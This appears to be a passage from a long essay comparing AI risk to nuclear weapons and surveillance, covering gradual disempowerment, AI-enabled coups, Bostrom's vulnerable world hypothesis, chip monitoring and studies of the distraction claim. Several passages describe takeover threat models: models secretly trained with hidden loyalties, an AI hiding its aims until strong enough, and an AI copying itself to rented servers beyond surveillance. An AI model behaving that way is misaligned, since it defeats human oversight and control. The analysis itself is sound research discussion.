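### A 10% chance once, or 1% a year

Sudden events are also not always more harmful than gradual ones. In May 2010 US share prices fell about 9% in a sudden crash that automated trading made worse, but they recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Kasirzadeh uses greenhouse gas emissions as an example of gradual harm, since each one does very little but together they can change the climate irreversibly. She adds that every new nuclear weapon slightly raises the risk of war, so even the bomb can illustrate a gradual danger.

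A small yearly risk can add up to more than a large one-time risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence, ends in permanent catastrophe, with no further risk afterwards. Suppose also that people have a 1% chance each year, for 50 years, of irreversibly losing control over their society. The chance that they keep control for all 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so the total risk is about 39.5%, nearly four times the risk from the single event. Any constant yearly risk above about 0.21% would add up to more than 10% over the same period.

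These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that both outcomes are equally bad and irreversible, that the yearly risk is constant, and that each year is independent of the others. Suppose instead that nobody knows whether institutions are robust, with no risk, or fragile, with a 2% risk every year. If the two are equally likely, the risk in the first year is still 1%, but the total over 50 years falls to about 32%.

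On Kasirzadeh's account, the yearly risk should grow as the damage builds up. If it rose evenly from 0.04% in the first year to 2% in the fiftieth, the total risk over the 50 years would be about 40%. But the risk over the first 25 years would be only 12%, compared with 22% if the yearly risk were a constant 1%. People who judged the danger by those first 25 years would badly underestimate it.

This arithmetic shows how probability accumulates, not how harm does. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, for example, is a repeated risk of a sudden event. Engels and colleagues calculated the risk from repeated tests of control over AI in the same way.

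### How people could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control over society without a collapse or an AI rebellion. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, a dependence that AI could end.

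The process starts in the economy. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors must do the same or lose business. Wages then make up a smaller share of national income. Ordinary households have less to spend relative to everyone else, so companies have less reason to make what those households want.

In a gradual loss of control, governments would come to depend less on their citizens. A state funded by taxes on wages needs people who are healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. Suppose these taxes provide 70% of its revenue. A strike that halved total wages for a year would cost it 35% of its income, which is a strong reason to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced most of that revenue and wage taxes provided only 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. With AI doing more of the state's work, it would also need fewer officials and soldiers,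 who can refuse orders.

People could also gradually lose control over culture as they get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI. Human taste would then have less influence over which ideas spread. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a related loss of understanding, in which people no longer know how finance, politics or science work.

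Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. For example, a government might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on influencing the law and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would replace more workers and have more money to spend. People could lose control this way even if every AI system followed its instructions. The loss becomes irreversible when people no longer have anything that the economy or the state needs, because they then have no means of forcing a change.

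The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Oil wealth has helped some rulers ignore their citizens, but Norway remained democratic after it discovered oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. These cases suggest that legal rights can outlast bargaining power, but they don't settle the matter, because pensioners and Norwegians still rely on human officials, police and soldiers to respect election results.

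Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that people who expected AI to sideline humans had overestimated how quickly it would happen. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that anyone who had known years ago what today's AI could do would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is good evidence against the fastest forecasts, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI can run a whole company. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

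### The November 2026 dispute

Ball uses "silent consensus" for a belief he says is common in the AI industry: that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. He says people hold this belief whether or not they like the outcome. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

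Ball (2026) warned in *The Silent Consensus* that much of AI policy will probably be made amid a series of urgent problems, such as newly discovered security flaws. A slow transfer of power could easily go unnoticed in those conditions.

The argument became a public dispute between companies a week later. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes little sense for humans to keep driving if AI is demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang, now in charge of AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for people to keep control of the future, though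 neither named Anthropic.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

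Amodei responded the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

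His distinction covers most of those remarks, since a car's emergency braking is a task. It doesn't easily cover an economy in which AI decides who receives what, although he offered that only as a possibility. A larger difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing power by delegating tasks. Without any vote to let AI govern, companies and ministries can hand over one job after another, each for a good reason, until the people formally in charge only approve decisions they no longer understand. Amodei accepts part of this concern, because he said AI should not build its successors without meaningful human supervision. Anthropic had already said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September.

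His rivals have the same problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That is more than a slogan, but the paper also describes continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative". A limit on superintelligence would not by itself stop less capable systems from replacing workers and officials.

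### A dictatorship that cannot end

A person could also use AI to take power from everyone else. This possibility connects the panopticon with nuclear weapons, because surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent. Its subjects would survive, but humanity would have lost its prospects, and Ord counts such an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse.

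Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, examined the danger of totalitarianism in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote in a 2005 preview for Econlib that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed control in China after Mao's. Caplan therefore asked what might prevent such changes in a future regime, such as technology that helped it detect dissent or kept its leader alive.

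AI could also keep a leader's goals in force after the leader dies. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI systems could preserve a detailed record of someone's goals and keep pursuing them for millions of years. A successor like Deng would then be unable to change course, provided the systems worked as intended and nobody outside could defeat them.

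Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he repeated the figure for Econlib (2008). The requirement that the government rule the whole world matters a great deal, because a dictatorship with free neighbours faces outside pressure and its citizens can see that other people live differently. In the chapter, he lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and raised it to 25% if only one remained.

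There is some evidence that surveillance can stabilise a regime, but it is limited. *AI-tocracy* found that facial recognition weakened unrest in China but did not eliminate it. Street cameras also do little to protect a dictator from disloyal insiders, who may be a greater threat than crowds. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

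*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, for instance, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

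Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state might openly replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty might survive when the army and civil service adopted the model. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

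A coup carried out with AI could take a few days, and the resulting dictatorship could last for centuries. Bentham's prison helps explain how the regime would keep its subjects obedient, and the comparison with nuclear weapons helps explain why a single failure to prevent the coup might be irreversible. An AI that always obeys would serve a dictator, but one trained to refuse illegitimate orders might also resist people who were right to correct it. A leader who replaced the army with AI would have nobody left to stop the AI if its aims differed from the leader's, so a coup led by humans could end with humans losing control to AI.

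### Objections from both sides

People who fear extinction worry that describing the loss of control as gradual makes the danger sound manageable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it could kill everyone long before governments had switched from taxing wages to taxing AI. A slow decline also gives people time to notice and respond, whereas a system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to act on them would give them none. Monitoring unemployment or trust in government would not reveal such a system.

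The two accounts are compatible. Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, predicts that people will lose or cede control of powerful AI, and that this will lead to a superintelligence nobody can control. On that view, gradual handover makes a sudden takeover easier, because the AI would already be running the power grid and writing the software meant to contain it. Keeping humans in important jobs would then guard against both dangers. The extinction argument still has the advantage of explaining why some measures can't wait for evidence of gradual harm.

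People who study surveillance have a different objection to connecting the two comparisons. If oppression becomes a serious concern only when it might last forever, its victims matter mainly because of what might happen to other people in the distant future. Kasirzadeh recalls that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI's social harms, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's own theory brings the two sets of concerns together, but partly by showing how social harms could grow into an existential catastrophe, so it is open to the same objection.

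The complaint is right about why oppression is wrong. The possibility that China's government might one day fall did not lessen the injury to the Uyghurs it detained in camps. Someone can consistently accept this and still believe that a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a temporary one. The conflict is over priorities. A charity that funds only work on permanent outcomes would pay for research on how a dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years, and might have nothing left for a lawyer for a man police arrested because of a false match.

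## Whether preventing catastrophe requires more surveillance

Preventing an AI catastrophe could expose people to mass surveillance. If one person with a capable AI could kill millions, a government might want to watch everyone who could do so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, warns that governments might respond to such threats with "intense surveillance" and try to keep AI "in the hands of a trusted minority". It adds that a small group with these powers could make its control over society permanent.

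In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that civilisation may one day need surveillance on this scale. The paper is about technology in general and mentions AI mainly as a tool for watching people.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

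The atomic bomb was a grey ball because its materials are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The government bans nuclear physics, but some of the students it expels guess the reason. It then tries to remove the materials, but people can't do without metal, and broken glass would remain everywhere even after a ban. Cities empty, and the authorities enforce the ban with paid informers, raids on homes and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the other, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

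Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, so that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

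Surveillance is the main remedy for only one kind of black ball, a weapon that almost anyone could use. Bostrom thinks that if the danger is two states that would each gain by striking first, the world needs stronger international institutions, and better domestic surveillance might even make matters worse. The bloodiest past wars were fought by modern states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens.

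He also explains why changing people's motives would achieve little against a weapon that anyone could use. Suppose a million people would use it, and devastating civilisation would take somewhere between one and a million users, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of willing users would then help only if devastation took more than 500,000 users, and the chance of that is log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5%. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

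### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates the remedy with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station looks at the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings.

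According to Bostrom, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. The price is an assumption about future technology. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Unlike Bentham's prison, this system has to work on people who don't care about being caught, so it must physically stop them in time.

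Bostrom does not say that governments should build the panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks no one can reasonably be confident that it is false. He says his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He lists despotism and timid conformity among the possible harms, and says he chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use it.

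He does endorse some narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored suppliers make synthetic DNA, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines.

An early reader, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, predicted that journalists would report the panopticon passage as a policy proposal. After Bostrom discussed the paper at a TED conference, Futurism's *Big Brother* reported that he argues mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. The article omits his condition that a sufficiently dangerous technology must exist. But he does write that if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to monitor its citizens on privacy grounds, unless it had another almost perfectly reliable safeguard.

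His argument about timing also matters now, because a system like this would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible, but suggests that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic. That is possible, but a frightened government could also take over the careful project and would have much less left to build.

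### Jungk, Winner and Scarry on nuclear power

People made similar arguments about nuclear technology in the 1970s. The journalist Robert Jungk coined the term "nuclear state" in February 1977, at a rally against a planned power station in Brokdorf, West Germany. A few days later, according to Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk’s Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, the public learned that the secret service had illegally bugged Klaus Traube. Traube managed a company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor, and the service suspected him of passing secrets to sympathisers of terrorism.

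In *The Nuclear State*, published in German that year, Jungk argued that a country with many reactors would need permanent policing, because terrorists could steal plutonium and the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. He expected employers to check workers for any sign of instability, including "an unorthodox life-style", and governments to combine public and private data banks into one system of warning and control. Some of this already existed at nuclear sites. Diamond (1981) describes American rules that required barriers, alarms, surveillance and, when necessary, deadly force.

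Jungk's predictions about control mostly came true at nuclear sites but not for the rest of the population. France gets most of its electricity from reactors and reprocesses plutonium, yet it hasn't put its whole population under the kind of control he predicted. Governments did build enormous databases, but mainly for other reasons. However, his forecast was never fully tested, because the plutonium economy he feared barely developed. For example, the reactor Traube's company was building never opened.

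The political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* helps to explain this result. Winner separated technologies that require a particular form of authority from those that merely suit it, and authority inside a technical system from authority over the society around it. He thought the atomic bomb clearly required authoritarian control inside the system, since any country that owns one needs a rigid chain of command, and that democracies then have to stop this kind of control from spreading to the rest of political life. Plutonium fuel worried him more, because it could be stolen. He quoted the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who had written in 1975 that after a theft the case for "turning the country upside down" to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming.

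On Winner's account, a laboratory with a dangerous AI model might need guards and vetted staff without anyone having to watch the public. The pressure to watch the public would come if somebody stole the model.

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons had already damaged American democracy, and her argument doesn't depend on surveillance. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) explains that she calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill very many. Under the US Constitution, Congress had to declare war and enough citizens had to be willing to fight it, but a president can launch missiles without either. In 1974 Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Scarry adds that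 the public typically learns 30 or 40 years later that a president considered using the bomb.

She points out that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons. The bomb can't be the whole explanation, because presidents also fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration, using conventional weapons and conscripts. Her point about concentrated power is stronger. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Restricting a dangerous technology to very few people makes it harder for a terrorist to obtain, but makes those people's positions more valuable to anyone planning a coup. Reserving the best AI for a trusted minority would carry the same risk.

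Scarry wants Congress to regain control over war, and she wants presidents to report each year how often they considered a nuclear strike. She ultimately wants to abolish nuclear weapons, and *Bomb Control*, a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks how that would happen.

### Eight million false alarms

Screening everyone for a very rare kind of person produces mostly false alarms, even when the test is good. If an AI system screens 8 billion people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags about 8 million innocent people, whether the world contains ten would-be mass murderers or ten thousand.

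Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the penalty. One in a million would be 8,000 people. If the system detects 99% of them, it flags 7,920 dangerous people along with the 8 million innocent ones, so about one in a thousand flagged people is dangerous. If there were only 80 dangerous people, the proportion would be about one in 100,000.

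Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support preventively jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this system flagged would mean jailing about a thousand innocent people per plotter. Reducing that to a hundred would require the false-positive rate to fall to 0.01%, and the government would still be jailing nearly 800,000 innocent people.

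A government could instead check each alert before acting. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, both tests would flag only about 8,000 innocent people, and roughly as many plotters. But the mistakes would often be related. For example, both tests might flag a chemist with an unusual hobby.

The system would also miss 80 of the 8,000 dangerous people. If each of those 80 could destroy a city, a 99% detection rate would be disastrous. The operators could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for flagging someone, but the system would then flag more innocent people too.

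A freedom tag would also repeat the test constantly. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% per day and errors were random, about 31% of people would be wrongly flagged at least once a year. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as farmers who buy fertiliser or members of a minority that the police already distrust.

### Fifty data centres or eight billion people

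If inspectors applied a test with the same false-positive rate to 50 data centres, they could expect one false alarm in every 20 rounds of inspection. Each false alarm would inconvenience a company, which has lawyers to contest it. How much a monitoring scheme threatens freedom therefore depends heavily on whom it covers.

| What the authorities monitor | Whose activity they see | What they could miss |
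|---|---|---|
| The largest data centres | A small number of companies and governments | Secret sites, or training spread across many small ones |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Laboratories and their suppliers | People with their own synthesis machines |
| Use of AI services | Every customer of the companies that run them | People who run a model on their own computer |
| Home computers | Almost everyone | Hidden or modified machines |
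| Freedom tags | Everyone, nearly all the time | AI systems that act without a person present |

Controls on AI chips belong near the top of this table as long as dangerous models need thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors might need to cover only the world's 50 largest data centres if things go well, but will more likely have to monitor much more computing, especially over time. It says that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe people's privacy, but that the risks from dangerous AI will probably outweigh the downsides of monitoring in most cases. Someone who accepts that judgement for data centres has no obvious reason to reject it for home computers if those become dangerous.

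Better training methods could make it possible to train dangerous models outside large data centres. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) imply that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train. One such chip would be enough after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or less than three years at the faster rate. Neither rate has to continue, but the wide range makes it hard to predict how long data-centre inspections would be enough. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls based on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train such a model.

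The spread could happen sooner if somebody published or stole a dangerous model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people can already run sophisticated models on their own machines. Ball argues that chips that checked for malicious use would contain a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst would let the government monitor everything people computed on them. He also expects such chips to push some users into an underground market.

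Engineers are trying to design chips that reveal less, as in Yonadav Shavit's scheme for checking training runs confidentially. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cautions that nobody has proved that such monitoring works at scale, and that a well-resourced attacker might break it and leak sensitive information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) accepts that governments might misuse such chips for control, but says it is unclear how much this would add to existing digital surveillance. Confidential reporting seems reasonable for a data centre, where the inspector wants one fact about a large training run, but it would be less reassuring on a home computer, where the authorities would want to know what the owner was doing.

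A dangerous model that was cheap to run would make it necessary to watch everyone only if one user could cause a catastrophe, no defence could limit the damage, and the user needed nothing else that was easier to control. Nuclear weapons do not meet the last condition. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor said a crude bomb was frighteningly simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium, so governments guard the plutonium. Someone who used AI to design a virus would still have to make it, which is why Bostrom wants to monitor DNA suppliers.

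Universal surveillance would also do little about loss of control over AI. A freedom tag records what its wearer types and sees, so the tags would not record the activity of an AI system that had copied itself to a rented server.

### Antidotes and the risk of tyranny

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that faster progress protects people better than surveillance does. New inventions can counter dangerous ones. For example, cheap, effective vaccines and better protective equipment could defend people against an engineered virus without anyone watching laboratories.

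Tabarrok uses Bostrom's urn to argue that faster research can make us safer. If the urn contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw several at once, the two may come out together, which also counts as safe. In an urn of four balls, drawing two at a time raises the chance of safety from a half to two-thirds. But the effect almost disappears in a larger urn, and with 1,000 balls drawn in pairs the chance is only 50.05%. Tabarrok has a better argument for cases where a black ball takes a while to do its damage, because faster research then makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. This argument still requires every black ball to have an antidote, and Bostrom thinks some weapons may have none.

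Tabarrok also argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. He expects at least 15% of people to resist a worldwide panopticon, and if the regime executed them all, it would cause the devastation that Bostrom wants to prevent. This is an extreme case, since few regimes kill everyone who resents them, but a permanent dictatorship could be a catastrophe with fewer deaths.

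When a commenter objected that Bostrom had never called his plan a cure for everything, Tabarrok conceded that he had been "a little sloppy" but maintained that mass surveillance would probably do more harm than good. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. It rejects worldwide surveillance as things stand, partly because it would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, and doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon would be enough. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a real example of people who wanted such a catastrophe, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to get weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

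The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that the hypothesis deserves serious attention, but in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* he proposes starting with a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. He also wants governments to treat totalitarianism as a priority risk. With a good map, governments could watch a few fields of research instead of everyone, but a terrorist could use the same map to find dangerous technologies. Nielsen sees a similar problem in AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired some power-seeking people to found the companies that now lead the field.

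### Making the watchers answerable

Some writers would accept more surveillance if the people doing it were also under scrutiny, as Bentham wanted his prison keepers to be. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they legitimately need.

Michael Nielsen goes further and asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs only where those are possible. He is encouraged by how badly governments have designed surveillance so far, because that leaves obvious improvements to make. They usually build it with little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different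 motives. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. That may be true for most of their users, but the Uyghurs whom China's police platform flagged were watched by a government that had no wish to protect their liberty, and better design will not help people in that position.

In a footnote, Bostrom sketches a way for the public to take part. When the AI detected something suspicious, it would send an anonymous version of the video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see the original only if at least ten voted to investigate. With 8 million false alarms a day, each person on Earth would have to review a video about every ten days. The share of false alarms that reached the authorities would depend heavily on the reviewers' prejudices. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of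 voting to investigate an innocent person, independently of the others, about 3% would get through, but if the chance were 10%, about 55% would.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the novelist David Brin argued that cameras were bound to spread, so citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watched them. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that the proposal ignores differences in power. A police officer who learns your name can look up your record and arrest you, but learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power.

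Schneier's objection is serious for any plan that relies on openness alone. A surveillance agency could publish its error rates every year, much as Scarry wants presidents to report how often they considered a nuclear strike. Citizens would then know how many innocent people the agency had flagged. But to protect those people, a court or parliament would also need the power to shut the system down, and the agency would have to obey.

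## What each comparison draws attention to in public opinion, law and contracts

Since 2023 several critics have argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, the nuclear comparison has a drawback even where it is accurate, because legislators, judges and newspaper readers who are alarmed about a future catastrophe may think less about the surveillance and sorting of people that the panopticon comparison describes.

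### The distraction claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that it was dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". The four had written a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of large language models. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media were polluting public information, and power was concentrating in a few hands.

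This was a little unfair, since the letter did include questions about whether machines should flood people with propaganda and automate away their jobs, though it treated both as future issues. Gebru and colleagues also agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They disagreed more deeply about who is responsible. They thought phrases like "powerful digital minds" shift the blame from companies to machines, and that the law should make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. The people they wanted lawmakers to hear from include some who are under surveillance, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls".

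Their point about responsibility holds whether or not anyone is distracted. A company that exploits its workers is just as responsible even if every newspaper is writing about extinction. The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from such harms is a factual one, and at first people mostly asserted or denied it without testing it. *Nature* also complained of distraction in a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as calling for "serious discussion about actual risks".

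### Three experiments with 10,800 people

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

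The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
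| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The only result that looks like distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points. That is less than 5% of the scale's range, and the effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, by contrast, people who read about extinction also came to think AI more capable of immediate harm. This slightly supports the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, though the effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi measured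 it again.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. Hoes and Gilardi emphasise bias, misinformation and job losses as the immediate harms, so the results bear only indirectly on surveillance.

The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about public debate as a whole. A participant can rate every danger highly, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. The experiments also measured people's views after a single sitting, while critics were worried about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded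 only that warnings about the distant future do not automatically make people less alert to current harms.

Readers' concern is also different from money, lobbying or legislative time, for which the evidence is patchy and mostly from 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' claim better, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with matters related to catastrophe. We can't tell from this what would have happened without the warnings about extinction, since ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI.

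### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

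Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. This method forces people to choose between worries, which a rating scale does not.

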